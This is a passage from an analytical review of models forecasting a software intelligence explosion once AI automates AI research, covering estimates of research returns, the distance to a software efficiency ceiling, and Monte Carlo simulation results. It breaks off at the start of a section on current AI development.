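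Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, written a here. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks, and it determines the supply of AI labour, X. As in Benjamin Jones's model, weak progress on some tasks holds back the whole, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written ε, lies between 0 and 1. Two limits then apply to research capacity R, with L human researchers:

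R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−ε))

Under the first limit, the company can't do more research than its combined human and AI workforce supplies. The second applies even if AI labour is unlimited, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With his central value of 0.61 for ε, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity at most about sixfold if it covers half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it covers nine-tenths.

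Each limit has its own returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the same measure for the second limit. In the long run the lower of the two replaces r, so progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks, and total capacity can't outgrow the workforce.

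In this model, AI never takes over every task. Tadepalli can therefore estimate the returns from the speed of automation today, but his equations don't describe a company after full automation, which is where the other models begin.

#### The efficiency estimate

Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, and that the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithmic units these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

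The 0.92 combines four measurements. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running openly released models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest is split equally among training computation for language models, training computation for image recognition and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale. Returns would be 1.36 using the price data alone and 0.1 using the scale-independent part alone.

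The choice of denominator makes at least as much difference. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at the leading companies, but the price data describe openly released models, many of which come from elsewhere. He reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate would give returns of 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would give 0.8. The same measurements of progress can therefore support returns below 1 or far above it, depending on which research inputs are counted.

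#### The capability estimate

No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. To calculate the share, he then needs to know how research work is distributed across tasks of different lengths.

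For this he uses 96 of METR's test tasks that people have timed. Among the longer tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 60 per cent of the work that remains. Together with the growth in staff and the value of ε, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The fit uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all (ε = 0), the returns are 1.3. With both changes, they are about 0.5. These ranges lie mostly below his central values, so the median of his simulations is 2.01 instead of 3.45.

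#### An explosion in half the draws

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of his six inputs. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 per cent of them, capability returns in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. In 37 per cent, capability returns exceed 1 but efficiency returns don't. He says that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which he chose to span the published evidence.

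He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth. He therefore recommends better measurement of efficiency in the leading models. The wide variation in estimates supports this, though the staff figures above suggest that researchers should measure research input with equal care.

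"Explosion" here means only that progress would keep accelerating if the returns never changed. Tadepalli's model has constant returns and no ceiling, so it does not predict how large or fast the acceleration would be. If returns declined in a straight line from 1.07, they would fall below 1 after 6.5 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. With p = 0.3 and D = 88, that is about six doublings, during which the speed would rise by 4 per cent. Many of the draws that count as explosions would look like ordinary exponential growth if the model included a ceiling.

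The similarity between Tadepalli's 1.07 and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is also weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Houlden's figure includes gains from capability, which double it, and corrections for fixed computing power, while Tadepalli's includes neither. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he names as one of its main limitations. The two estimates also aren't fully independent, because both use Epoch's work on image recognition.

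### Why history may not be enough

Ho and Whitfill state their objection in the title of a 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Even with a long historical record, λ and β can be hard to separate. The data for the American economy contain 66 yearly observations, but productivity and research input rose together so closely that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the data are therefore equivalent to only about three observations for separating λ from β.

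The ratio is less affected by this problem than its parts are. Assuming that more research helps at all, Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. But they can't reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes the effect exists must have reasons beyond these data. This test isn't possible for most of the software fields, because each has only one growth rate.

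Even a perfect historical estimate of r would leave p unknown, because when two quantities grow together at steady rates, their history can be used to estimate only the ratio p/β. The evidence is therefore weakest for p, the input that sets the height of the peak.

An experiment could vary the inputs separately. A company might give several groups of AI researchers the same chips and the same problem, but different numbers of copies. Doubling the copies would raise the pace by 11 per cent if p is 0.15 and by 52 per cent if it is 0.6, but noise could easily hide that difference. Ten times as many copies would make progress 1.4 times as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second. Changing the chips while keeping the copies fixed would measure the computing bottleneck over a much wider range of ratios of chips to copies than companies have tried.

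To measure β, the same group could work on an old version of the software and on one that is ten doublings better. With p = 0.3, the pace on the newer version would be 44 per cent of the pace on the older one if r is 2.5, 18 per cent if r is 1.2, and 12.5 per cent if r is 1. Telling an r of 1.2 from an r of 1 would take many repetitions. The AI may also have read papers describing later improvements to the old software, which would make progress on that version look too easy and the estimate of r too low.

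Such experiments would probably have to use small models, and their results might not carry over to the largest ones, but they would replace guesses for λ and α with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues take a related approach, estimating elasticities from current work inside AI companies.

### Whether returns fall as a field matures

Every estimate in this section treats r as constant over the period it covers. The linear-decline model also needs evidence that r itself falls as software improves. The finding that ideas get harder to find isn't enough, because it means only that β is above zero, while a falling r requires β to rise.

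Davidson and Houlden support the decline in returns by comparing software with the average field of technology. That comparison covers different fields at different stages, so it can't show that returns in any one field changed as it aged. The economy may have lower returns than software because it includes activities that research improves only slowly, such as construction or personal care.

Computer hardware doesn't fit the pattern well. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Returns may have declined, but the two estimates cover different products, and both may be too high. Even so, returns of five in an industry already decades old suggest that maturity doesn't always bring returns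 down to the average.

Chess is the most promising field for detecting a fall in r, since Stockfish's record is continuous. It has the lowest r of Epoch's five fields, but its efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added neural networks, which doesn't fit a steady decline in returns. Splitting the record into an early and a late half would give estimates of r with a standard error of roughly 0.2 each. A fall of 0.5 between the halves, as large as the one Davidson and Houlden subtract for the years to 2030, would be less than two standard errors of the difference, too small to establish with confidence even with the best dataset in the group.

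## Estimating the distance to the ceiling

Researchers can estimate the starting returns at least roughly from research history, but they can't estimate D, the distance to the ceiling, the same way, because no AI system has come close enough to a ceiling to show where one lies. Instead, they compare AI training with human learning, or guess how long past rates of improvement can last. Their estimates range from about one order of magnitude to sixteen, partly because they measure different things.

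### Two directions of improvement

With a better training algorithm, a company can train an equally capable AI with less compute, or a more capable one with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats both as a single shift in the curve of capability against training compute.

Software progress can mean getting more capability from a fixed training budget or getting the same capability from a smaller one. These are equivalent far from any limit but may differ near one. Davidson and Houlden define the ceiling as the limit on the first, and they suspect that the limit on the second is much closer. Training a human-level AI must take more computation than GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. If software could shrink the budget by 11 orders of magnitude, a company could train a replacement for its researchers with 10^17 operations, which one Nvidia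 H100, the chip that *GATE* uses as its reference, could perform in under two minutes. At 16 orders of magnitude, training would take about a thousandth of a second.

Measuring the distance in capability avoids this absurdity, but the result is very hard to check. An AI 11 OOMs above the starting point is as capable as one trained with the starting algorithms using 10^39 operations. *GATE* caps sustainable computation on Earth at about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, so nobody is likely to train the second AI for comparison. Davidson and Houlden list among their assumptions that the recent relationship between computation and capability continues far beyond any training run that could test it.

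The closer limit also restricts how many copies fit on the same chips, which is another reason most of the 88 doublings would have to come from greater capability.

Both limits hold for a given stock of chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect better or more numerous chips to allow further software improvements, and they estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude. AI could therefore keep improving past the software ceiling as hardware improved.

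### The human brain as a yardstick

Davidson and Houlden build their range of 6 to 16 OOMs in two steps, starting with the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) take 10^24 operations. They assume that a company uses 10^28 operations to train the first fully automating system, a tenth of what Epoch expects the largest company to be able to use by the end of the decade. They also assume that each of these operations does as much useful work as one in the brain. On these assumptions, AI is 4 OOMs less efficient at learning than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen this to 2–6 OOMs.

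They then list the ways in which a learner could beat the brain.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 times |
| An algorithm free of the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
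| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high figures gives 14. Davidson and Houlden find 14 extremely high and think they may have counted some gains twice, so they lower it to 10. Adding the 2–6 OOMs from the first step gives a total of 6–16 OOMs.

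Some of the factors overlap. Three of the seven entries concern data, and a learner with 100,000 times as much data would probably gain less from better quality than one with only a lifetime's worth. Coordination between copies improves how a group of AIs works together and has little to do with training efficiency. Nothing in the paper determines how large the correction should be. Multiplying the middle values of the factors' ranges gives about 9 OOMs, and the middle of the corrected range is 7, so the correction lowers the estimate by about two OOMs, or 16 software doublings.

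The entry for more data is the largest. It relies on the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a 2022 DeepMind result on how to balance a language model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Under this law, the best balance is about 20 pieces of text for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, which correspond to parameters, and takes in perhaps 10^9 data points at one a second. By this standard, it has far too little data for its size, and a smaller model with more data could match it using about 4.5 OOMs less computation. Davidson and Houlden caution that the best balance for a brain may be completely different.

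The Chinchilla argument and the comparison of 10^28 operations with 10^24 both estimate a saving in computation at fixed capability. Davidson and Houlden add up savings of this kind and treat the total as room for greater capability. This assumes that an algorithm that saves a certain factor at human level would save the same factor on much more capable systems, which may be true but has no evidence yet.

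Most of the other entries are guesses: Davidson asked people with relevant knowledge how large each gain might be, and had others review the answers. The human-variation entry rests on a little arithmetic. If doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, a gain of 100 points is equivalent to about ten times the computation. The entry for a better learning algorithm covers whatever the other entries leave out, and no known physical limit rules out a factor of 3,000 or 3 million instead of 30. Davidson and Houlden concede that this gain and the one from escaping the brain's physical constraints could plausibly exceed their upper figures, and they call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

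The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment on the paper that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very large explosions. Davidson agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty. The range may also be too narrow at the bottom. Its lower figure of 4 OOMs is the product of seven minimum gains, and it drops by half an OOM for every threefold gain that turns out not to exist. The comparison also leaves out the brain's head start from evolution, which shaped its learning algorithm before birth.

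### Estimates with other starting points

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same list of gains but assumes a first system trained with 10^29 operations. This figure is based on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 being as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With 10^29 operations, the gap to human learning is 5 OOMs and the total is 9–15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12. The note treats the 5 as exact, which makes its range narrower than 6–16 without additional evidence. Davidson and colleagues also give about 12. Davidson contributed to all three estimates, so their agreement adds little.

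Each tenfold increase in the computation assumed necessary to train an AI that can fully automate research moves the starting point one order of magnitude further from the brain. Under this method, the harder it is to train such an AI, the more room it has to improve itself afterwards.

*GATE* counts from the start of 2025 and lets its users set the maximum software efficiency anywhere between 50 and 10^8 times the level of that date, which is 1.7 to 8 OOMs. The default is 10^4 in its table of inputs and 10^5 in the text. The paper calls the number highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it:

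- A theorem on the minimum size of a network suggests that 10^11 operations might be enough to reach the accuracy of a leading image-recognition model that took 4 × 10^21, a saving of about 10 OOMs.
- A lifetime of human learning takes 12 OOMs less computation than an earlier estimate by Davidson for training human-level AI, which was 10^36 operations.
- Algorithms have improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or 4 OOMs since 2014, and *GATE* expects another 4 with a probability above one half.

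The first argument's estimate of the room for improvement is probably too high. In the theorem, the minimum size of a network depends on the number of training examples, but the calculation uses ImageNet's 1,000 categories, as if the dataset had one picture for each. With the dataset's roughly 1.3 million pictures, the same arithmetic gives a saving of 4 to 5 OOMs. The second estimate again depends on the assumed training run, and replacing 10^36 with Davidson and Houlden's 10^28 cuts the saving from 12 OOMs to 4. With both changes, all three arguments give estimates near *GATE*'s default.

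Comparing *GATE*'s estimates with Davidson and Houlden's requires subtracting the progress made before full automation. If full automation comes in 2030, that progress is 2 OOMs on *GATE*'s trend and 3 in Davidson and Houlden's forecast. *GATE*'s default ceiling then leaves 1 to 3 OOMs, its highest leaves 5 or 6, and software would have reached the lowest ceiling before full automation. The two ranges barely overlap, largely because *GATE* covers only the current paradigm of deep learning, while the list of ways to beat the brain includes learning algorithms that nobody has invented.

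In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave the lowest figure in the debate, arguing that an explosion driven by software alone would not last beyond about one OOM of algorithmic progress. Their reason is scarce computing power, which would limit the acceleration but not the software level. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes a forecaster who thought such an explosion about 65 per cent likely and expected it to last 2–3 OOMs. Both figures are guesses about the length of the acceleration, and such guesses are compatible with a distant ceiling. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software progress slows after about 3 OOMs, although they put the ceiling at 12.

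### Comparison with measured gains

Davidson and Houlden point out that even the low end of their range exceeds any gain on record. Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain over any period. *GATE* counts 4 OOMs since 2014 by multiplying yearly rates across successive systems. An improvement of 11 OOMs would be nearly three times as large as those 4 OOMs on a logarithmic scale.

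These measurements mostly track the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability, and Davidson and Houlden expect limits to come sooner in that direction. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects some measurements in the other direction, which compare models trained with the same computation and estimate how much more the older one would have needed to match the newer one. The gains range from almost nothing to tenfold a year, with higher figures over longer periods. At tenfold a year, a gain of 11 orders of magnitude would take 11 years.

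Past gains suggest how far a trend can be trusted, but they can't locate a ceiling, since a field that has improved a hundredfold may have one OOM left or ten. *GATE* assumes in its third argument that progress will continue for about as long as it already has, which is a reasonable default when nothing else is known. On that basis, 4 OOMs from 2025 is a better central guess than 14.

### What each distance implies

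The formulas for the straight-line decline give a peak speed and a total gain for each distance. The table uses p = 0.3, an initial speed-up of 8 and eight software doublings per OOM. Peaks are relative to the speed just after full automation. Gains are years of overall progress made in the first year, calculated with the same numerical integration as before. The last row shows the top of Davidson and Houlden's range without the correction for double counting.

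| Distance after full automation | Peak, r0 = 1.2 | First-year gain, r0 = 1.2 | Peak, r0 = 2.5 | First-year gain, r0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 OOMs (*GATE*'s default, at most) | 1.08 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 OOMs (bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range) | 1.2 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 11 OOMs (their midpoint) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 72 | 10.3 |
| 16 OOMs (top of their range) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 500 | 14.8 |
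| 20 OOMs (top without the correction) | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2,400 | 18.4 |

With r0 at 1.2, the position of the ceiling matters surprisingly little once it is more than a few OOMs away. Moving it from 6 OOMs to 16 adds less than two years of progress to the first year, because the loop is still far from the ceiling when the year ends. With r0 at 2.5, software gets most of the way there within the year, so the gain rises almost in step with the distance. Each additional OOM also multiplies the peak speed by about 1.5. The correction for double counting, which lowers the midpoint by two OOMs, therefore cuts the peak by more than half. (As before, training time would probably keep a real company well below the highest of these peaks.)

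The table treats r0 and the distance as independent, which makes the nearer ceilings look more favorable than they should. Under the last section's formula linking them, r0 is above 1 only if more than about 4.3 OOMs remain. A ceiling 3 OOMs away would give an r0 of 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. If *GATE*'s default is right, the distance to the ceiling determines whether the loop accelerates at all.

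Under the same formulas, Davidson and Houlden are closer to their critics. With r0 at 1.2, speed peaks a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so acceleration lasts 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, 1.8 if it is 11 and 2.7 if it is 16. Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast of at least several OOMs with Erdil and Barnett's forecast of one, but their own median returns and the nearest ceiling in their range also give one OOM of acceleration. The difference is large only when returns are high, as with r0 = 2.5 and a distance of 11 OOMs, where acceleration lasts 6.6 OOMs.

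## Simulations over uncertain inputs

The tables so far treat each input as known, but nobody knows any of them well. Davidson and Houlden therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input, run the model, and repeat this many times. The share of runs that reach a given result is their probability for that result.

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
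|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, f | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting returns, r0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of overall progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The simulations draw the distance evenly from its range. For the other three inputs they use log-uniform distributions, in which every doubling of the value is equally likely, so f falls between 2 and 4 as often as between 16 and 32. With these distributions, r0 is above 1 in 58 per cent of draws.

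### Where the initial speed-up comes from

The range for f depends on how Davidson and Houlden define full automation. They place it at the point where AI supplies 900 times as much research labour as the people it replaces, which is a compromise. If they started at ten times the labour, the explosion would begin slowly and take years, and the growth in computing power that the model leaves out would matter much more. If they waited for 100,000 times the labour, a large part of the explosion would already be over.

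They then collect estimates of how much faster software would improve than it did in 2020–2024.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, one overall question | 10 |
| Same survey, separate questions about each source of speed-up | 28 |
| Interviews about working with less computing power | 21 |
| Breakdown of what abundant labour could improve | 5 for a weaker AI, 417 for a stronger one |
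| Production model with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15 |

The survey had five respondents. Their answers to the overall question ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, and their separate estimates for sources such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments combined to a mean of 14. These figures are for overall progress. Davidson and Houlden double them because software has supplied only half of it. (If computing power kept growing as usual, the software figures would be 9 and 27.)

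The interviews and the breakdown come from the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. AI researchers told them that with a tenth of the computing power they would work about 40 per cent more slowly. With a few further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21. For the breakdown, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gains from smaller and better-designed experiments, better choices about which to run, and less wasted computing power. This method gives a speed-up of 5 for an AI that only programs as well as the best people, and 417 for one that also matches the best researchers.

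Figures from Chan and colleagues allow another check. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day with its computing power for running models. AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so these tokens could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is 20,000 AI copies per researcher. In the production model, 20,000 copies at human speed give a speed-up of 20,000^0.3, or about 20.

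Nearly all these estimates for a comparable AI lie above the median of 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. That seems reasonable, but f still depends on a few people's opinions and on a production model with no good evidence for its λ.

### Results

A run passes the first test if some one-year period contains at least three years of overall progress, which is 24 software doublings. Ten years of overall progress is 80 doublings.

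| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to 60, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. For scale, they note that AI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and about three more to reach o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

Most runs that make three years of progress in a year make that progress within four months. The same is true of runs that make ten years of progress in a year.

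The *AI 2027* forecast is more aggressive than the median run in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. It allows eight months to get from an AI that matches the best programmers to a superintelligent AI researcher, a step that Davidson and Houlden estimate at six years of progress. It then allows five months for perhaps four more years of progress, which would make ten years in 13 months. About a fifth of Davidson and Houlden's runs are at least that fast.

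### Which input decides which result

One commenter on the paper explained the 57 per cent with a hand calculation. If r stayed at exactly 1, software would improve at a constant pace. That pace would have to be six times the recent one, because software alone must supply three years of progress, half of which normally comes from chips. So f has to be above 6, which happens in 60 per cent of draws.

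With falling returns, the required f depends on r0. The next table gives the smallest f for which 24 doublings occur within some one-year period, calculated from the exact solution with p = 0.3 and D = 88.

| r0 | Smallest f for three years of progress in one |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 15 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 |

The largest f in the simulation is 32, so a loop with r0 below about 0.73 can't pass the test, which rules out 27 per cent of draws. With r0 above 1.5, as in 40 per cent of draws, almost any f is enough. The initial speed-up f decides the outcome only in the remaining third. Averaging over r0 and f alone, with p and D fixed at their medians, gives 57 per cent, the same as the full simulation, so p and D hardly affect this result.

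Software can make ten years of progress in one year only if the ceiling is at least ten years of progress away, which is true in 60 per cent of draws, and r0 is high enough for the loop to cover that distance before it slows down. The commenter tested this by removing one obstacle at a time. The probability of ten years in one was about 60 per cent without a ceiling, and about the same with r0 fixed at its maximum of 3.6. With returns that stay constant until software hits the ceiling, it was 33 per cent, close to 0.6 × 0.6. The gradual decline of r lowers it further, to 18 per cent.

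In the exact solution, with f at 8 and p at 0.3, r0 must exceed about 2.3 if the ceiling is 11 years away and about 1.5 if it is 16 years away. Averaging over r0 and D alone gives about 17 per cent. The commenter found that changing the initial speed-up moved the result by five to ten percentage points.

The shape of the decline matters at least as much. In the same calculation, using the early-decline curve (m = 2) lowers the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 17 per cent to about 3 per cent. The simulation draws its inputs from wide ranges but uses the same shape in every run, so a different shape could easily change its 18 per cent estimate to 3 or 33 per cent.

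### Letting the speed-up arrive gradually

In the main model, AI replaces every researcher overnight. A variant starts from current AI instead. The boost to software progress begins at 10 per cent and rises linearly to the value drawn for f over five years, during which computing power grows about 4,000-fold.

| Result | Main model | Gradual variant |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years in one year | 56% | 59% |
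| At least ten years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least three years in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least ten years in four months | 12% | 24% |

(The main model's figures differ by a point from those above, perhaps because Davidson and Houlden ran it again with new random draws.)

The main model lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for easy improvements that weaker AI would use up in advance. The gradual-start variant simulates the early years directly, so it drops this deduction, and its median r0 is 1.7, with a range from 0.57 to 5.1. For the same reason, its ceiling is 9 to 19 years away instead of 6 to 16. Davidson told a reader that a gradual start with unchanged inputs would make the explosion slower, but that these changes to the inputs had a bigger effect than the change to the model.

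The exact solution supports him. If the main model used the variant's ranges for r0 and D, with f and p at their medians, the probability of ten years of progress in one year would rise from 17 per cent to about 44 per cent. The simulated variant gives 32 per cent, so the gradual start itself lowers the probability.

The higher figures are not necessarily better. The two sets of inputs should describe the same loop, but after three years of overall progress the variant's median r has fallen only to 1.34 rather than 1.2. The variant also applies the full feedback from software to research labour from the first day, when people still do much of the work. With r0 at 1.7, this feedback would make software improve more than five times as fast after those three years of progress, even before multiplying by f. Since f is also supposed to measure the effect of AI labour, the variant probably counts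 part of the same gain twice.

### Objections and replies

Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, although r = p/β. They do this because the evidence is about r, the ratio of two growth rates, but they acknowledge that it might seem more natural to draw p and β and calculate r. If history shows that r is 2 and a run draws a high p, then β must also be high for the run to match the history. This is a good reason, and p has little effect on progress over a whole year.

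Independence is harder to defend for f and p. In the production model, replacing each researcher with 30 fast copies speeds up progress by a factor of 30^p × 30^α. If λ is fixed at 0.6 and only α, the share of labour in research, is uncertain, then a p of 0.15 implies an f of about 4 and a p of 0.6 implies an f of about 230. A company where labour matters more than computing power would get both a bigger jump at the start and a sharper acceleration afterwards. The simulation pairs high values of one with low values of the other as often as with high values, which makes extreme outcomes in both directions too rare.

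Davidson accepts that his range for the ceiling is probably too narrow, so he reran the simulation with the upper bound raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about one in ten.

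Another reader complained that a paper of about 40 pages, with a growth model from economics and a Monte Carlo simulation, looks like evidence even though many of its inputs are guesses, and that busy readers would remember the percentages and not the caveats. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, that most of the paper estimates the inputs from several angles, and that a precise model lets others see and change his assumptions. He did remove the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts, and accepted that lay readers easily overestimate how much evidence supports such forecasts.

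Both are partly right. The hand calculations above reproduce the main results from two inputs at a time, so the simulation's complexity does not obscure where those results come from. They also show that the simulation adds little to the ranges its designers chose. The 57 per cent follows almost entirely from the judgements that r0 is centred slightly above 1 and f is centred on 8. If the median r0 were 0.8, which one disputed correction could produce, the percentage would be far lower.

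One reader shared Tadepalli's doubt that any number of weaker researchers could match a much better one. Davidson replies that the model needs only small steps in ability. If a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, and each further step of the same size speeds up research by the same factor, the model can combine these steps without assuming that many weaker researchers could replace a much better one.

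Davidson then tested the size of the steps. His median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research about four times as fast (6.6 software doublings at p = 0.3). A second calculation, from the *AI 2027* survey and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. Taken at face value, the lower figure would make each doubling of training efficiency worth about 1.1 software doublings instead of 2, and would reduce the median r0 from 1.2 to about 0.7. Davidson thinks the gap is smaller than it looks, because Greenblatt assumes that some of the extra compute goes into more and faster copies. This is still the most worrying of the checks, because the forecast depends on whether r0 is above or below 1.

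Davidson also estimated that tripling a company's computing power would make progress two or three times as fast. In his example, ten years of progress would then take six months instead of twelve, but the total for the year would rise only to about eleven years, because software progress slows quickly once r is below 1. He is less comfortable about data. AI researchers would have to produce their own training material, and he calls leaving this out one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions.

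### Two later models without a ceiling

Two studies from 2026 use the same law of motion but put no upper limit on software. Davidson co-wrote both, so they aren't independent checks on his earlier simulation.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and better software speeds up chip design. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

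Five per cent sounds too little to matter. A simplified version with two technologies, not taken from the paper, shows why it can. Let AI research labour be proportional to software times hardware, and let AI do all the software research but only a share s of the hardware research. Progress then accelerates if

r_software + s · r_hardware > 1

Hardware has had high returns, estimated at five or more. At s = 0.05 and returns of 5, hardware adds 0.25 to the left side, enough to lift a software loop with returns of 0.8 above the threshold. In software-only models, such a loop always fades. The estimates measure returns to all research spending, so labour alone would contribute less.

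The simulation produces a singularity, so no ceiling is in effect. A model in which every technology has an upper limit can't produce infinite output at any date. Chan and colleagues confirm that the paper's conditions are those under which research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time. The paper also finds that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

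How useful such a date is depends on how far returns are above the threshold. In the single-loop model with r0 = 2.5, the date of infinity under constant returns is within about ten days of the date when progress is fastest in the model with a ceiling. With r0 = 1.2, constant returns give infinity after about 11 months, but with a ceiling the pace hardly rises. The headline result leaves out this margin above the threshold, so six years may mark a dramatic acceleration or very little change.

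Chan and colleagues' scenario of a tenfold rise in the pace of software progress uses the basic law of motion with α = 1, which leaves out computing power. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or returns of about 1.39. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months, the recent figure for training efficiency. A year of today's progress would then take five weeks.

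This scenario is cautious because it starts at today's pace, with no jump at full automation. With an initial speed-up of 8, the same acceleration would take about two months.

Its λ of 1.40, however, is far from cautious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra people helped one another instead of duplicating work. Davidson and Houlden's equivalent, p, is 0.3. With that value and the same returns of 1.39, the tenfold rise takes nearly six years in the smooth version of the model, compared with about 15 months at 1.40. The 17-month result therefore depends mainly on λ, which is much harder to estimate from historical data than r.

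Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, but their calculation leaves this out, and it matters even over 8.5 doublings. If r fell in a straight line from 1.39 to zero at a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the pace would peak at about 4.6 times its starting value. With a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away, it would peak at about nine times, so the tenfold rise wouldn't quite happen anywhere in Davidson and Houlden's range of ceilings.

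They acknowledge that r is uncertain. For two of the three fields, its 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, and they name most of the biases already described, such as the missing improvements after pretraining and the past growth in computing power. They also warn that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster.

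## What current AI development shows

The models in the last section start at full automation, which no company has reached. But AI already does part of the research, so a weaker form of the loop is running now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if a company's human staff and computing power stopped growing.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

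In their test, progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

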